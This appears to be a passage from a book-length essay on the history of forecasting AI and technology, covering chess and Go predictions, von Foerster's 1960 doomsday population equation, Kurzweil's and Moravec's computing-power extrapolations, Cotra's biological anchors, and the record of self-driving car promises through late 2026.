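A forecaster can also get the date right for the wrong reason. Hsu's ten years for Go ended in 2017, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, so his date was excellent. But he expected the winning machine to search at least a trillion positions a second using rules written by people, and AlphaGo did not work that way. Fotland had the opposite record. He doubted brute force and rightly said that a Go program would have to play "smart like a person", but he tried to supply the smartness himself, one pattern at a time. Simon was wrong about both the date and the method.

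The close forecasts for chess all date from after 1980, when a known method was already improving steadily and at a measurable rate. Coulom was in a similar position in 2014, when his own method had been improving for eight years, but he was wrong because a better method arrived. A measured trend can help predict what the current approach will achieve, but it can't show when someone will find a better one, which would bring the date forward.

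The most persistent errors were about what a computer's victory would imply about its other abilities. Simon expected a computer chess champion within ten years and machines with the full range of human thought not long after. Kasparov, in his 1989 interview, supported his claim about chess by asking whether anyone could imagine a machine writing a novel or poetry, or conducting the interview. The New York Times said a future win at Go would be a sign that AI was beginning to be as good as the real thing. All of them assumed that machines would acquire intellectual abilities together, which Chalmers later called an open question. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but programs that could conduct a decent interview arrived only in the 2020s, about 25 years later.

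### Redefining intelligence after each success

When a machine masters a task, people often stop counting the task as a sign of intelligence. Chess had long been considered a test of intellect. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues wrote that many people argued a successful chess machine would prove either that thinking can be modelled or that chess does not involve thinking. By 1996 Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the Deep Blue team, was saying that "this chess project is not AI". In his view, people call a problem AI until they understand it, and then it becomes computation.

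This complaint is partly fair. A person who plays chess at a high level can also hold a conversation, learn another game and plan a journey, so chess skill is decent evidence of general ability in people. Deep Blue could do none of these other things, and its chess skill was no evidence that it could. The complaint also predates Kasparov's defeat, so it did not begin as an excuse for it. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, Schaeffer objected in the early 1990s that most work on chess programs was "engineering, not science", and expected the usual methods to yield little more of interest to AI researchers. Hofstadter later reacted similarly in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, saying that Deep Blue played very good chess but "so what?", since it taught him nothing about how people play.

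Hofstadter reasonably changed his mind about chess. He had thought that winning required general intelligence, and a machine won without it. That mistake should also have made him less sure of his judgment about other tasks. It is unfair to say that only real intelligence could do something, watch a machine do it, and then make the same claim about the next task just as confidently. It is also unfair to set a test of performance and object to the machine's method only after it has passed.

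The complaint about narrowness was also weaker against AlphaGo than against Deep Blue. AlphaGo itself could only play Go, but DeepMind's training method was far more general. In 2017 the company used one learning method to produce programs that played chess, shogi and Go. Each program started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Deep Blue's chips had the movements of the chess pieces built into them, so nobody could have done the same with them.

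Shortly before the match with Lee Sedol, Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* called no-limit poker with ten players the last game at which people were still better than computers. In 2019 a program beat leading professionals at no-limit poker, playing against five of them at a time.

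## 1960 to 2022: dates read off growth curves and brain comparisons

Vinge based his range of 2005 to 2030 largely on the growth of computer hardware. Other forecasters similarly fitted a curve to past growth and extended it to find the year it would reach some critical level. The chess engineers did this well because they had measured how much stronger their program became with deeper search. Nobody had such a measurement for general intelligence, so forecasters had to choose the critical level by argument. Some chose infinity, and others chose the computing power of the human brain.

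### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday*, a 1960 article in *Science*, that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois who worked on cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. The article is about people rather than machines, but it contains a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, and later writers fitted the same kind of curve to the world economy.

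Let N be the number of people and a the yearly growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per person. Then

dN/dt = aN.

If the growth rate a stays constant, the population grows exponentially as N = N₀e^(at), where N₀ is the starting population and t is the time in years. It doubles every 0.69/a years, or about every 35 years at 2 percent a year. It becomes very large but remains finite at every date.

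Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and space. The population then levels off, as a population of fruit flies does in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed the opposite for people. Because humans communicate and cooperate, a larger population might overcome natural hazards better and grow faster. They wrote this as a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants fitted to the data.

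The case k = 1 is the simplest. The growth rate is then proportional to the population, which gives dN/dt = a₀N². It follows that 1/N falls by the same amount, a₀, every year. A quantity that falls steadily reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/N reaches zero, N is infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and its general formula is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

where t₀ is the date of the singularity and K is another constant. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. With 67 years left in 1960, the next doubling would take about 34 years, the one after that 17, then 8, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit in before t₀. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the formula had the population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

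Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

For 1960, the time remaining is 66.87 years. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people. The table compares the results for 1960 and later years with the World Bank figures in FRED's *Population, Total for World*.

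| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8 percent too low |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 11 percent too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5 percent too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12 percent too high |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 3.4 times too high |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 12 times too high |

### Why the population formula failed

This was a good forecast for three decades. *Science* printed letters from mathematicians and demographers who called the work ridiculous, according to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), but in the 1970s and 1980s the equation did better than most demographers' projections. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern said the equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993.

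The formula was wrong about the growth rate before it was wrong about total population. Its growth rate, 0.99 divided by the years remaining, should rise every year. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* puts the real peak at 2.3 percent in 1963, three years after the article appeared, with growth falling below 1 percent by 2020. The formula's rate overtook the real one in about 1975, and by 1990 it was 2.7 percent, compared with an actual 1.7 percent. The total still looked right because the formula had been too low in the 1960s and its later overestimate of growth cancelled that error. Anyone checking only the total would have noticed the failure almost twenty years late.

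Technology continued to feed the growing population, as von Foerster and colleagues had expected, but a larger, more capable population no longer meant faster growth, because people had fewer children. Births fell from about five per woman in 1960 to 2.2 now, and from 32 to 16 per thousand people a year, according to the mathematician Hart (2026) in *News just in*. The population took 48 years to double from two to four billion and another 48 to reach eight billion in 2022, so growth had slowed from hyperbolic to roughly exponential. In dozens of countries, the worry is now too few births, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

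The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. The formula does leave this out, but the criticism is unfair to the article, whose last part calls for smaller families. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady, and puts the necessary cut in the birth rate at about half.

The choice of 13 November was a joke; Cohen points out that it was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, but its margin of error was 5.5 years either way, from 2021 to 2032, which is too wide to single out a day. The margin measured only how tightly the 24 estimates fixed the date if the formula was right. It did not include the main risk, which was that the formula would stop working.

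The article contains other hints that its authors were enjoying themselves. They ran the formula backwards to find when the population was a lone "Adam" and got 200 billion years ago, far longer than astronomers' estimates of the universe's age. They also warned that emigrants to space could not be given permits to return. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the work with von Foerster, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), and says it was meant to show that people should limit population growth themselves before the planet's limits did it for them. The subtitle supports this reading, since it says the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown".

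### The same curve for the world economy

The population formula implies a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, those ideas make it possible to feed more people, and growth speeds up. In an essay released as a recording by SSC Podcast (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the loop broke around 1960, when extra wealth stopped producing extra people, and that AI might restore it if money could buy machine researchers.

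In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a modern version of the hyperbola to world economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, as von Foerster's rose with population, but random shocks produce a spread of possible futures. The median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman took the result as a sign that steady growth of a few percent a year is historically unusual and may give way to an explosion or a collapse. He did not expect infinite output, which a finite planet cannot produce.

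The main objection is that no one measured world output in 5000 BCE, or even in 1500. Economists reconstruct it by estimating how many people were alive and multiplying by an assumed income near subsistence, so much of the early curve consists of guesses about population. Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2020 that the evidence is too poor to distinguish one smooth hyperbola from a few separate periods of steady growth, such as a farming period and an industrial one. The distinction matters for the forecast because a hyperbola implies a date when growth explodes, while a series of separate periods gives no date for the next one.

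The last sixty years are also the best measured, and they fit the hyperbola badly because world economic growth has not accelerated since the 1960s. The random shocks in Roodman's model can account for a slow half-century, but von Foerster's curve also kept matching world population through decades of slowing growth before its totals became wrong.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, whose forecast for chess was only a year out, is the best-known person to put a date on the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, reports two dates that he has repeated for years. He predicts that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do, which is a very demanding definition of AGI. He also predicts that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, which he calls the singularity.

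Both dates rest on what *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) presents as a general law of biological and technological evolution. Each stage of progress produces better tools for building the next, so progress accelerates. As a technology becomes more useful, it also attracts more money, which speeds up progress further. Any one method eventually reaches its limits, but another then replaces it. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. He expected another method to replace it, because he counted chips as the fifth method, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors.

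His evidence was a chart of how many instructions per second $1,000 bought on each of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The figure doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. The line on his chart curved upwards, whereas exponential growth would have made it straight.

The mathematics is in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = cW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds that the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially, so that

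dW/dt = c·e^(bt)·W,

where b and c are constants. The solution is a double exponential, in which the logarithm of W itself grows exponentially.

A double exponential eventually exceeds any exponential, but it remains finite on every date, so Kurzweil's singularity is not a singularity in von Foerster's sense. In the appendix, Kurzweil shows that dW/dt = W² would produce infinite knowledge at a finite time, but he rejects this because matter and energy appear to be finite. By "singularity" he means the stretch of the curve that looks vertical to people with unaided brains. His date therefore depends on how steep the curve must be to count as vertical.

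The derivation is weakest at W, because nobody has measured the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The data cover only V. The equations describe one process that could have produced those data, but many others could have too, including some that would slow down. The trend is a curve through data on 49 machines, and calling it a law of evolution makes it sound more reliable.

Kurzweil also wrote that progress would get "literally out of our control", but he expected people to merge with the machines, so that the resulting intelligence would still represent human civilisation. The growth curve supports neither this hope nor Vinge's fear, because it shows how much computing a dollar buys, not who would direct it.

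### From computing power to a human brain

To turn the curve into a date for human-level machines, Kurzweil needed to know how much computing a brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University had already worked out a way to estimate it.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, because people understand its job fairly well. Besides sensing light, the retina detects edges and movement, making about a million such detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If its tissue does about as much computing for its size, matching the whole brain would take about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions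 a second.

The last step is the shakiest, because the retina does one specialised job and most of the brain does other things. In an earlier version, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got 10 trillion, a tenth of his later figure. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls plotting the falling cost of computing and predicting that a $10,000 computer would reach that level by about 2020 or 2030. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* predicted that cheap machines would have brain-level hardware in the 2020s.

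Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10¹⁶ calculations a second, for a machine that reproduces what each region of the brain does. Simulating every neuron in detail would take more: 10¹¹ neurons, times 10³ connections each, times 10² signals a second, times 10³ calculations per signal, makes 10¹⁹. His formula for S, the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys, was

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00.

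For 2023, 3.4 raised to the power 1.23 is about 4.5. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives an exponent of 16, so $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second, the computing power of one brain. By 2049 it would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, Kurzweil's figure for ten billion brains, or the human race. He put the world's yearly spending on computing at about a trillion dollars, enough for a billion machines at $1,000 each. People would then add a billion times the computing power of all human brains every year, which is apparently where the billionfold increase comes from.

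On a curve this steep, large errors in estimating the brain's computing power barely change the date. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁹ calculations a second instead of 10¹⁶, the predicted year moves from 2023 to about 2031. Kurzweil could reasonably say that the exact figure did not matter much. But the steepness also made his dates very sensitive to any slowing of the curve.

Growth in computing power per dollar did slow. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading graphics card for home computers, went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599 and performed about 83 trillion standard 32-bit operations a second. That is about 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000, a two-hundredth of Kurzweil's forecast for 2023. Less precise arithmetic, which is good enough for much AI work, narrows the gap to a factor of perhaps 20. Making up a factor of 200 takes about eight years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, and about nineteen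 if it doubles every two and a half years.

Moravec's more modest forecast did better. By 2017 a $700 graphics card exceeded 10 trillion operations a second, and the RTX 4090 came close to his later figure of 100 trillion. In 2022, however, a home computer with such a card could not do the general intellectual work of a person. The hardware was not enough, as Chalmers had argued when he called software the bottleneck. In a talk published by the website Edge, Kurzweil said that many observers agreed about the hardware, but that it was "more controversial" whether the software would be ready. He expected the software to come from studying the brain and copying its methods, and his date of 2029 allows about six years for this work after the hardware is available.

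### Grading Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil also published many smaller predictions with dates, so his record can be checked. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In 2010 he graded his own 147 predictions for 2009, judging 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. If the first two groups count as successes, his success rate by his own grading was 86 percent.

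Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Garfinkel's at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the same chapter and published the results in 2013. About 42 percent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", half the score Kurzweil gave himself. Much of the gap comes from vague wording, since a prediction that computers would be common in some form can pass or fail depending on what the reader counts as common. Kurzweil also knew what he had meant, and treated a prediction as essentially correct if it came true a year or two late. Some of his predictions were plainly false, such as that people would create most text by dictating to speech recognition software.

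Kurzweil's predictions did worse in the second round, in 2020, when Armstrong had 34 volunteers grade 105 predictions for 2019. The volunteers rated about 24 percent true or weakly true, and about two-thirds false or weakly false. Kurzweil's twenty-year forecasts were more over-optimistic than his ten-year ones, which is the opposite of his claim that forecasters overestimate short-term change and underestimate long-term change because they ignore exponential growth.

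Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions described plausible events but dated them too early. He expected people in 2019 to use computers mostly through gestures and spoken conversation. Computers that could hold a decent conversation arrived a few years later, though people still mostly use keyboards and touchscreens. The grades are therefore a stronger reason to expect his dates to be too early than to dismiss the events themselves. His date of 2029 had not yet arrived as of December 2026.

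### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil asked how much computing it takes to run a mind. By 2020 it was clear that training a neural network takes more computing than running it. Thousands of computers might spend months training a network that could then run on one. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* on the amount of computing needed for training.

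"TAI" stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a threshold for effects on society, though her model dates the moment when someone can afford to train such a system. It works like this:

1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does. Cotra used 10¹⁵ operations a second, the central figure in a companion report by Joseph Carlsmith, who thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. She assumed that a transformative system would need about ten times as much to run.
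2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train that system with the algorithms of 2020.
3. Reduce this number over time as researchers find better algorithms. Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years, up to a limit.
4. Work out how many operations the largest project could buy in each year. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷, and she assumed this would double every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, until it levelled off at about 1 percent of the largest country's economic output.
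5. Find the first year in which the project could buy enough.

Cotra used a range of values for the uncertain quantities, so the result was a spread of probabilities over dates.

Biology matters most in the second step. Cotra used six anchors because nobody knew which comparison was right. For the lowest, she compared training to growing up. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. For the highest, she compared training to evolution and added up the operations of every nervous system in the line of animals leading to humans. She estimated roughly 10²⁵ operations a second over about 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ in total.

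The other four lie in between. One assumes that the system needs about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. The other three assume a brain-sized network and estimate its training from the observed relation between a network's size and the amount of training it needs. They differ in how long the system must act before it gets feedback on its performance: seconds or minutes, hours or days, or months or years. Training takes far more computation if each round of feedback requires a simulated year of action rather than a minute.

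Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors a combined weight of 65 percent, the genome and evolution anchors 10 percent each, and the lifetime anchor 5 percent. She kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were too low. Her median date was about 2050.

Suppose, for example, that training takes 10³⁵ operations with 2020 algorithms. At 2020 prices this would cost 10¹⁸ dollars, more than 10,000 times the world's yearly economic output. By 2047 hardware would be about 1,800 times cheaper per operation, and better algorithms would have cut the number of operations by the same factor. Training would then cost about $310 billion, less than 1 percent of a United States economy that had grown by 3 percent a year. On these assumptions, training becomes affordable in the late 2040s.

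### What seventeen orders of magnitude mean in years

The highest anchor, 10⁴¹, is 17 orders of magnitude above the lowest, 10²⁴. The number of years between them depends on how fast the available computing grows. If the only change were that the computing a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, getting from the lowest anchor to the highest would take 141 years. Adding Cotra's rates for algorithms and spending makes effective computing grow about 2.5 times a year, which shortens this to 43 years. If spending had already levelled off, it would take about 67 years.

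The lowest anchor, the amount of computing in a human upbringing, has already been partly tested. Training Google's language model PaLM in 2022 took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a human brain performs in 32 years on Cotra's central estimate. PaLM wrote fluent text and answered many questions but did not transform the world economy, so that much computing was not enough with 2022 methods. This is consistent with the low weight Cotra gave this anchor.

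Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the amount of computing done by a brain, or by evolution, has no causal connection with when engineers will succeed, because they are not building brains and a different method can need far more or far less computing. He pointed out that nobody would use the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts, an equally biological figure, to predict when AI will arrive. He also noted that Moravec's comparisons had produced dates of the same kind decades earlier, and that Cotra's median was once again about thirty years away.

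Chess supports him on this point. An estimate of how many positions Deep Blue had to examine each second, based on Kasparov's brain, would have been wrong by almost eight orders of magnitude. In Go, a new method later greatly reduced the search a machine needed. But Cotra's anchors cover 17 orders of magnitude, so the true figure could still fall within their range despite an error of eight.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were useful as rough bounds. It would be surprising if human engineers needed more computing than the whole of evolution, so the date by which they could afford that much is a rough upper bound on when AI might arrive. Defenders also argued that explicit assumptions have an advantage over a feeling that AGI is thirty years away, because people can find a wrong number in a model and replace it.

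In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 60 percent by 2050. She had partly changed the threshold, because she had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the rest. She also gave more weight to the anchors that required less computation, since systems trained on short tasks were proving more useful than she had expected.

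Cotra's assumed growth rates turned out to be much too low. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months, while Cotra had assumed two to three years. It also found that the computing used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of four to five a year, compared with less than two under Cotra's combined rates for hardware and spending. Analysts who later updated the inputs got a median of about 2030.

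The requirement of 10³⁵ operations used above shows why. OpenAI's GPT-3, one of the largest language models of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude fewer. At Epoch's rates, effective computing grows about thirteenfold a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, and would close that gap in a little over ten years. Crossing the whole range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ would take fifteen years instead of 43.

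In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that compute-based models now generally have central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. They want independent researchers to challenge these models as rigorously as others challenge climate and economic models, because the models increasingly influence investment.

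The corrections support Cotra's defenders, since the faulty numbers were visible and others could fix them. But they moved the median by twenty years without anyone learning anything new about how much training a human-level system needs. That estimate still comes from the biological comparison Yudkowsky rejected, and the faster rates depend on spending that cannot keep multiplying for long. If the cost of a $1 billion training run tripled every year, it would exceed $200 billion after five years and the present annual output of the United States after ten. If the required amount of training is near the top of the range, the money will run out before training reaches it, and the remaining progress will have to come from cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

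## 2004 to 2026: predictions about self-driving cars

Driving resembles most human work more than chess or Go does, because drivers must handle streets that nobody designed for machines and other people who break the rules. Its history is therefore a better guide to how forecasts about such work turn out. Forecasts about driving have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In 2004 two economists doubted that anyone could program a computer to turn left across traffic, and in 2016 Ford promised cars without steering wheels by 2021.

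### A left turn and a desert race

In *The New Division of Labor*, a 2004 book on how computers change the job market, Levy and Murnane argued that computers replace people at tasks that someone can describe in rules, and that people would keep the rest. One of their examples was a driver turning left against oncoming traffic, who has to judge the speed of the approaching cars, the gaps between them, the pedestrians on the far side and whether the other drivers have noticed. Drivers can do this without being able to explain how, so a programmer has no rules to write down. Hubert Dreyfus had made much the same argument about chess. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for the left turn, but they gave no date and did not call the task impossible.

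The evidence at the time supported them. In March 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held its first Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles. DARPA (2004) offered $1 million for the fastest time under ten hours on a 142-mile desert course. Fifteen vehicles qualified, and according to DARPA none finished.

Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm did best. Scientific American reported that about nine minutes after the start, Sandstorm's laser scanner detected a gate and the vehicle adjusted its course, but not enough to avoid knocking down fence posts on both sides of the road. Carnegie Mellon's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come* reports that Sandstorm covered 7.4 miles, misjudged a sharp bend by six inches and got stuck.

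### What changed between 2004 and 2007

Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. The winner, Stanford University's Stanley, took just under seven hours and averaged 19.1 miles an hour, according to Vision Systems Design.

Like Sandstorm, Stanley measured distance with laser scanners, but it handled errors better. When the vehicle bounced, a small error in its estimate of its tilt could make flat ground ahead look like a wall. Stanley's software therefore treated every measurement as uncertain and marked an obstacle only when two nearby points probably differed in height by more than such errors could explain. To set the thresholds, a person drove the car across the desert while the program counted the ground under the wheels as safe. This cut the share of safe ground mistaken for obstacles from about an eighth to almost nothing.

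The lasers could map the ground only a short way ahead, which limited the car's speed. Stanley's software learned from camera images what the ground the lasers had found safe looked like, then searched the picture for similar ground further away, so nobody had to write a rule for what a desert road looks like. In a draft on trucking, the sociologist Karen Levy (2021) later made the general point that, with machine learning, it matters less than it used to that a task "be clearly definable and repeatable".

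DARPA's third race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, took place on about 60 miles of mock city streets at a disused air base. The vehicles had to obey California traffic law among cars with human drivers, and the qualifying rounds included turns across oncoming traffic. Six of the eleven finalists finished. Within about three years of Levy and Murnane writing about the left turn, machines were making it, though on a closed course.

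Google hired several leading members of these teams and started its own project in 2009. Probabilistic maps, which Stanford researchers described in 2010, helped take the cars onto public roads. A car first records how brightly each small patch of a street reflects its laser, and how much that brightness varies between visits. Later it finds its position by matching new readings to the map, giving less weight to patches that vary. This can locate the car to within about ten centimetres, far more precisely than satellite navigation usually does. Neural networks also helped, by greatly improving the recognition of pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles after 2012.

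### Promises from 2012 to 2019

Companies began promising self-driving cars once the demonstrations looked convincing. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2013 Nissan said it would have such cars ready for sale by 2020. In 2016 Ford said that by 2021 it would produce a car without a steering wheel or pedals in high volume for taxi services, and BMW also chose 2021 for its first fully automated model. General Motors (GM), which had bought the start-up Cruise, told investors in 2017 that it would launch a large robotaxi service in 2019.

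Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, made the most promises with specific dates. In December 2015 he expected "complete autonomy" in about two years. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. In the last days of 2025, eight years after that deadline, a Tesla owner reported such a coast-to-coast drive, with a person supervising. In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year, "for sure".

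| Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people experience it by 2017 | Driverless service open to the public in Phoenix in 2020 | 3 years |
| Nissan, 2013: self-driving cars ready for sale by 2020 | None on sale | At least 6 years |
| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy by about the end of 2017 | Some Teslas drove unsupervised in a few cities in 2026 | At least 8 years |
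| Ford, 2016: high-volume robotaxis by 2021 | Ford closed the venture building the system in 2022 | Abandoned |
| GM, 2017: large robotaxi service in 2019 | First driverless fares in 2022, service closed by 2024 | 3 years for a small service |
| Musk, 2019: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | About 1,300 | At least 6 years |

Brin's forecast was the best of these, and on a generous reading it came true. From April 2017, members of the public in Phoenix could ride in cars from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, though with an employee at the wheel. Musk's forecasts were worse partly because he promised more. Waymo restricted its cars to places it had prepared, while Musk wanted every Tesla to drive itself almost anywhere.

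In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, GM's robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and regulators accused the company of withholding the dragging from its first account of the crash. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

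### The services in late 2026

Waymo runs the largest service in the United States. In February it reported 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas (Waymo, 2026). At the end of October it was operating in 15 US cities, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. A few days later Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, put its traffic at more than 500,000 trips a week with about 4,000 vehicles.

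Mileage grew faster still. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023, and the total reached 271.3 million by June 2026. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, also reports a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would have meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

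Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

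These are Waymo's own comparisons, and they depend on how it estimates the human rate. It starts from police records, leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, and raises the injury rate to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that last correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review but that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on those roads, but weak evidence about other roads.

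Tesla's robotaxi service is far behind what Musk promised, but it is growing quickly. It started in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and human supervisors. By July 2026 Tesla was reporting 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). In December its fleet had passed 1,300 vehicles, and the company announced 10 million autonomous miles, but it did not say whether this total included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Counting only driverless miles, Tesla's best week was 558,000, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week in the second quarter (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

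Tesla's safety record is harder to judge. Its first robotaxi safety report, summarised in DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), covered 3.1 million miles in seven cities without an injury. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over those miles. If that estimate is right, cars with the same injury-crash rate as human drivers would have had about a one in 8,000 chance of avoiding any. But Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Tesla's two-seat Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic who writes as Motorhead (2026) interprets the federal crash reports as showing that robotaxi crashes were rising faster than mileage.

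China has services on a similar scale. Baidu's Apollo Go reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in late October 2025, about as many as Waymo had provided that spring, and its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide were running paid driverless taxis. The Chinese companies publish much less about their crashes than Waymo does, so outsiders cannot compare their safety with Waymo's.

### Why the service came so long after the demonstration

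Thirteen years passed between the Urban Challenge and the first driverless service open to the public. Six years later, robotaxis still did very little of the driving in the United States. Waymo drove 3.9 million miles a week, about one mile for every 16,000 that Americans drove.

Rare situations explain much of the delay. Suppose an awkward event, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, happens once in 100,000 miles. A car in the Urban Challenge would have had less than a one in 1,000 chance of encountering it in 60 miles, but Waymo's fleet would encounter it about 39 times a week. There are many kinds of rare event, and the organisers of a demonstration can leave most of them out.

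In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights at many junctions. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that waiting cars blocked streets. In 2026 the company stopped using freeways for more than two months. Its driverless taxis also still use some human labour. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter, about four for every 100 rides.

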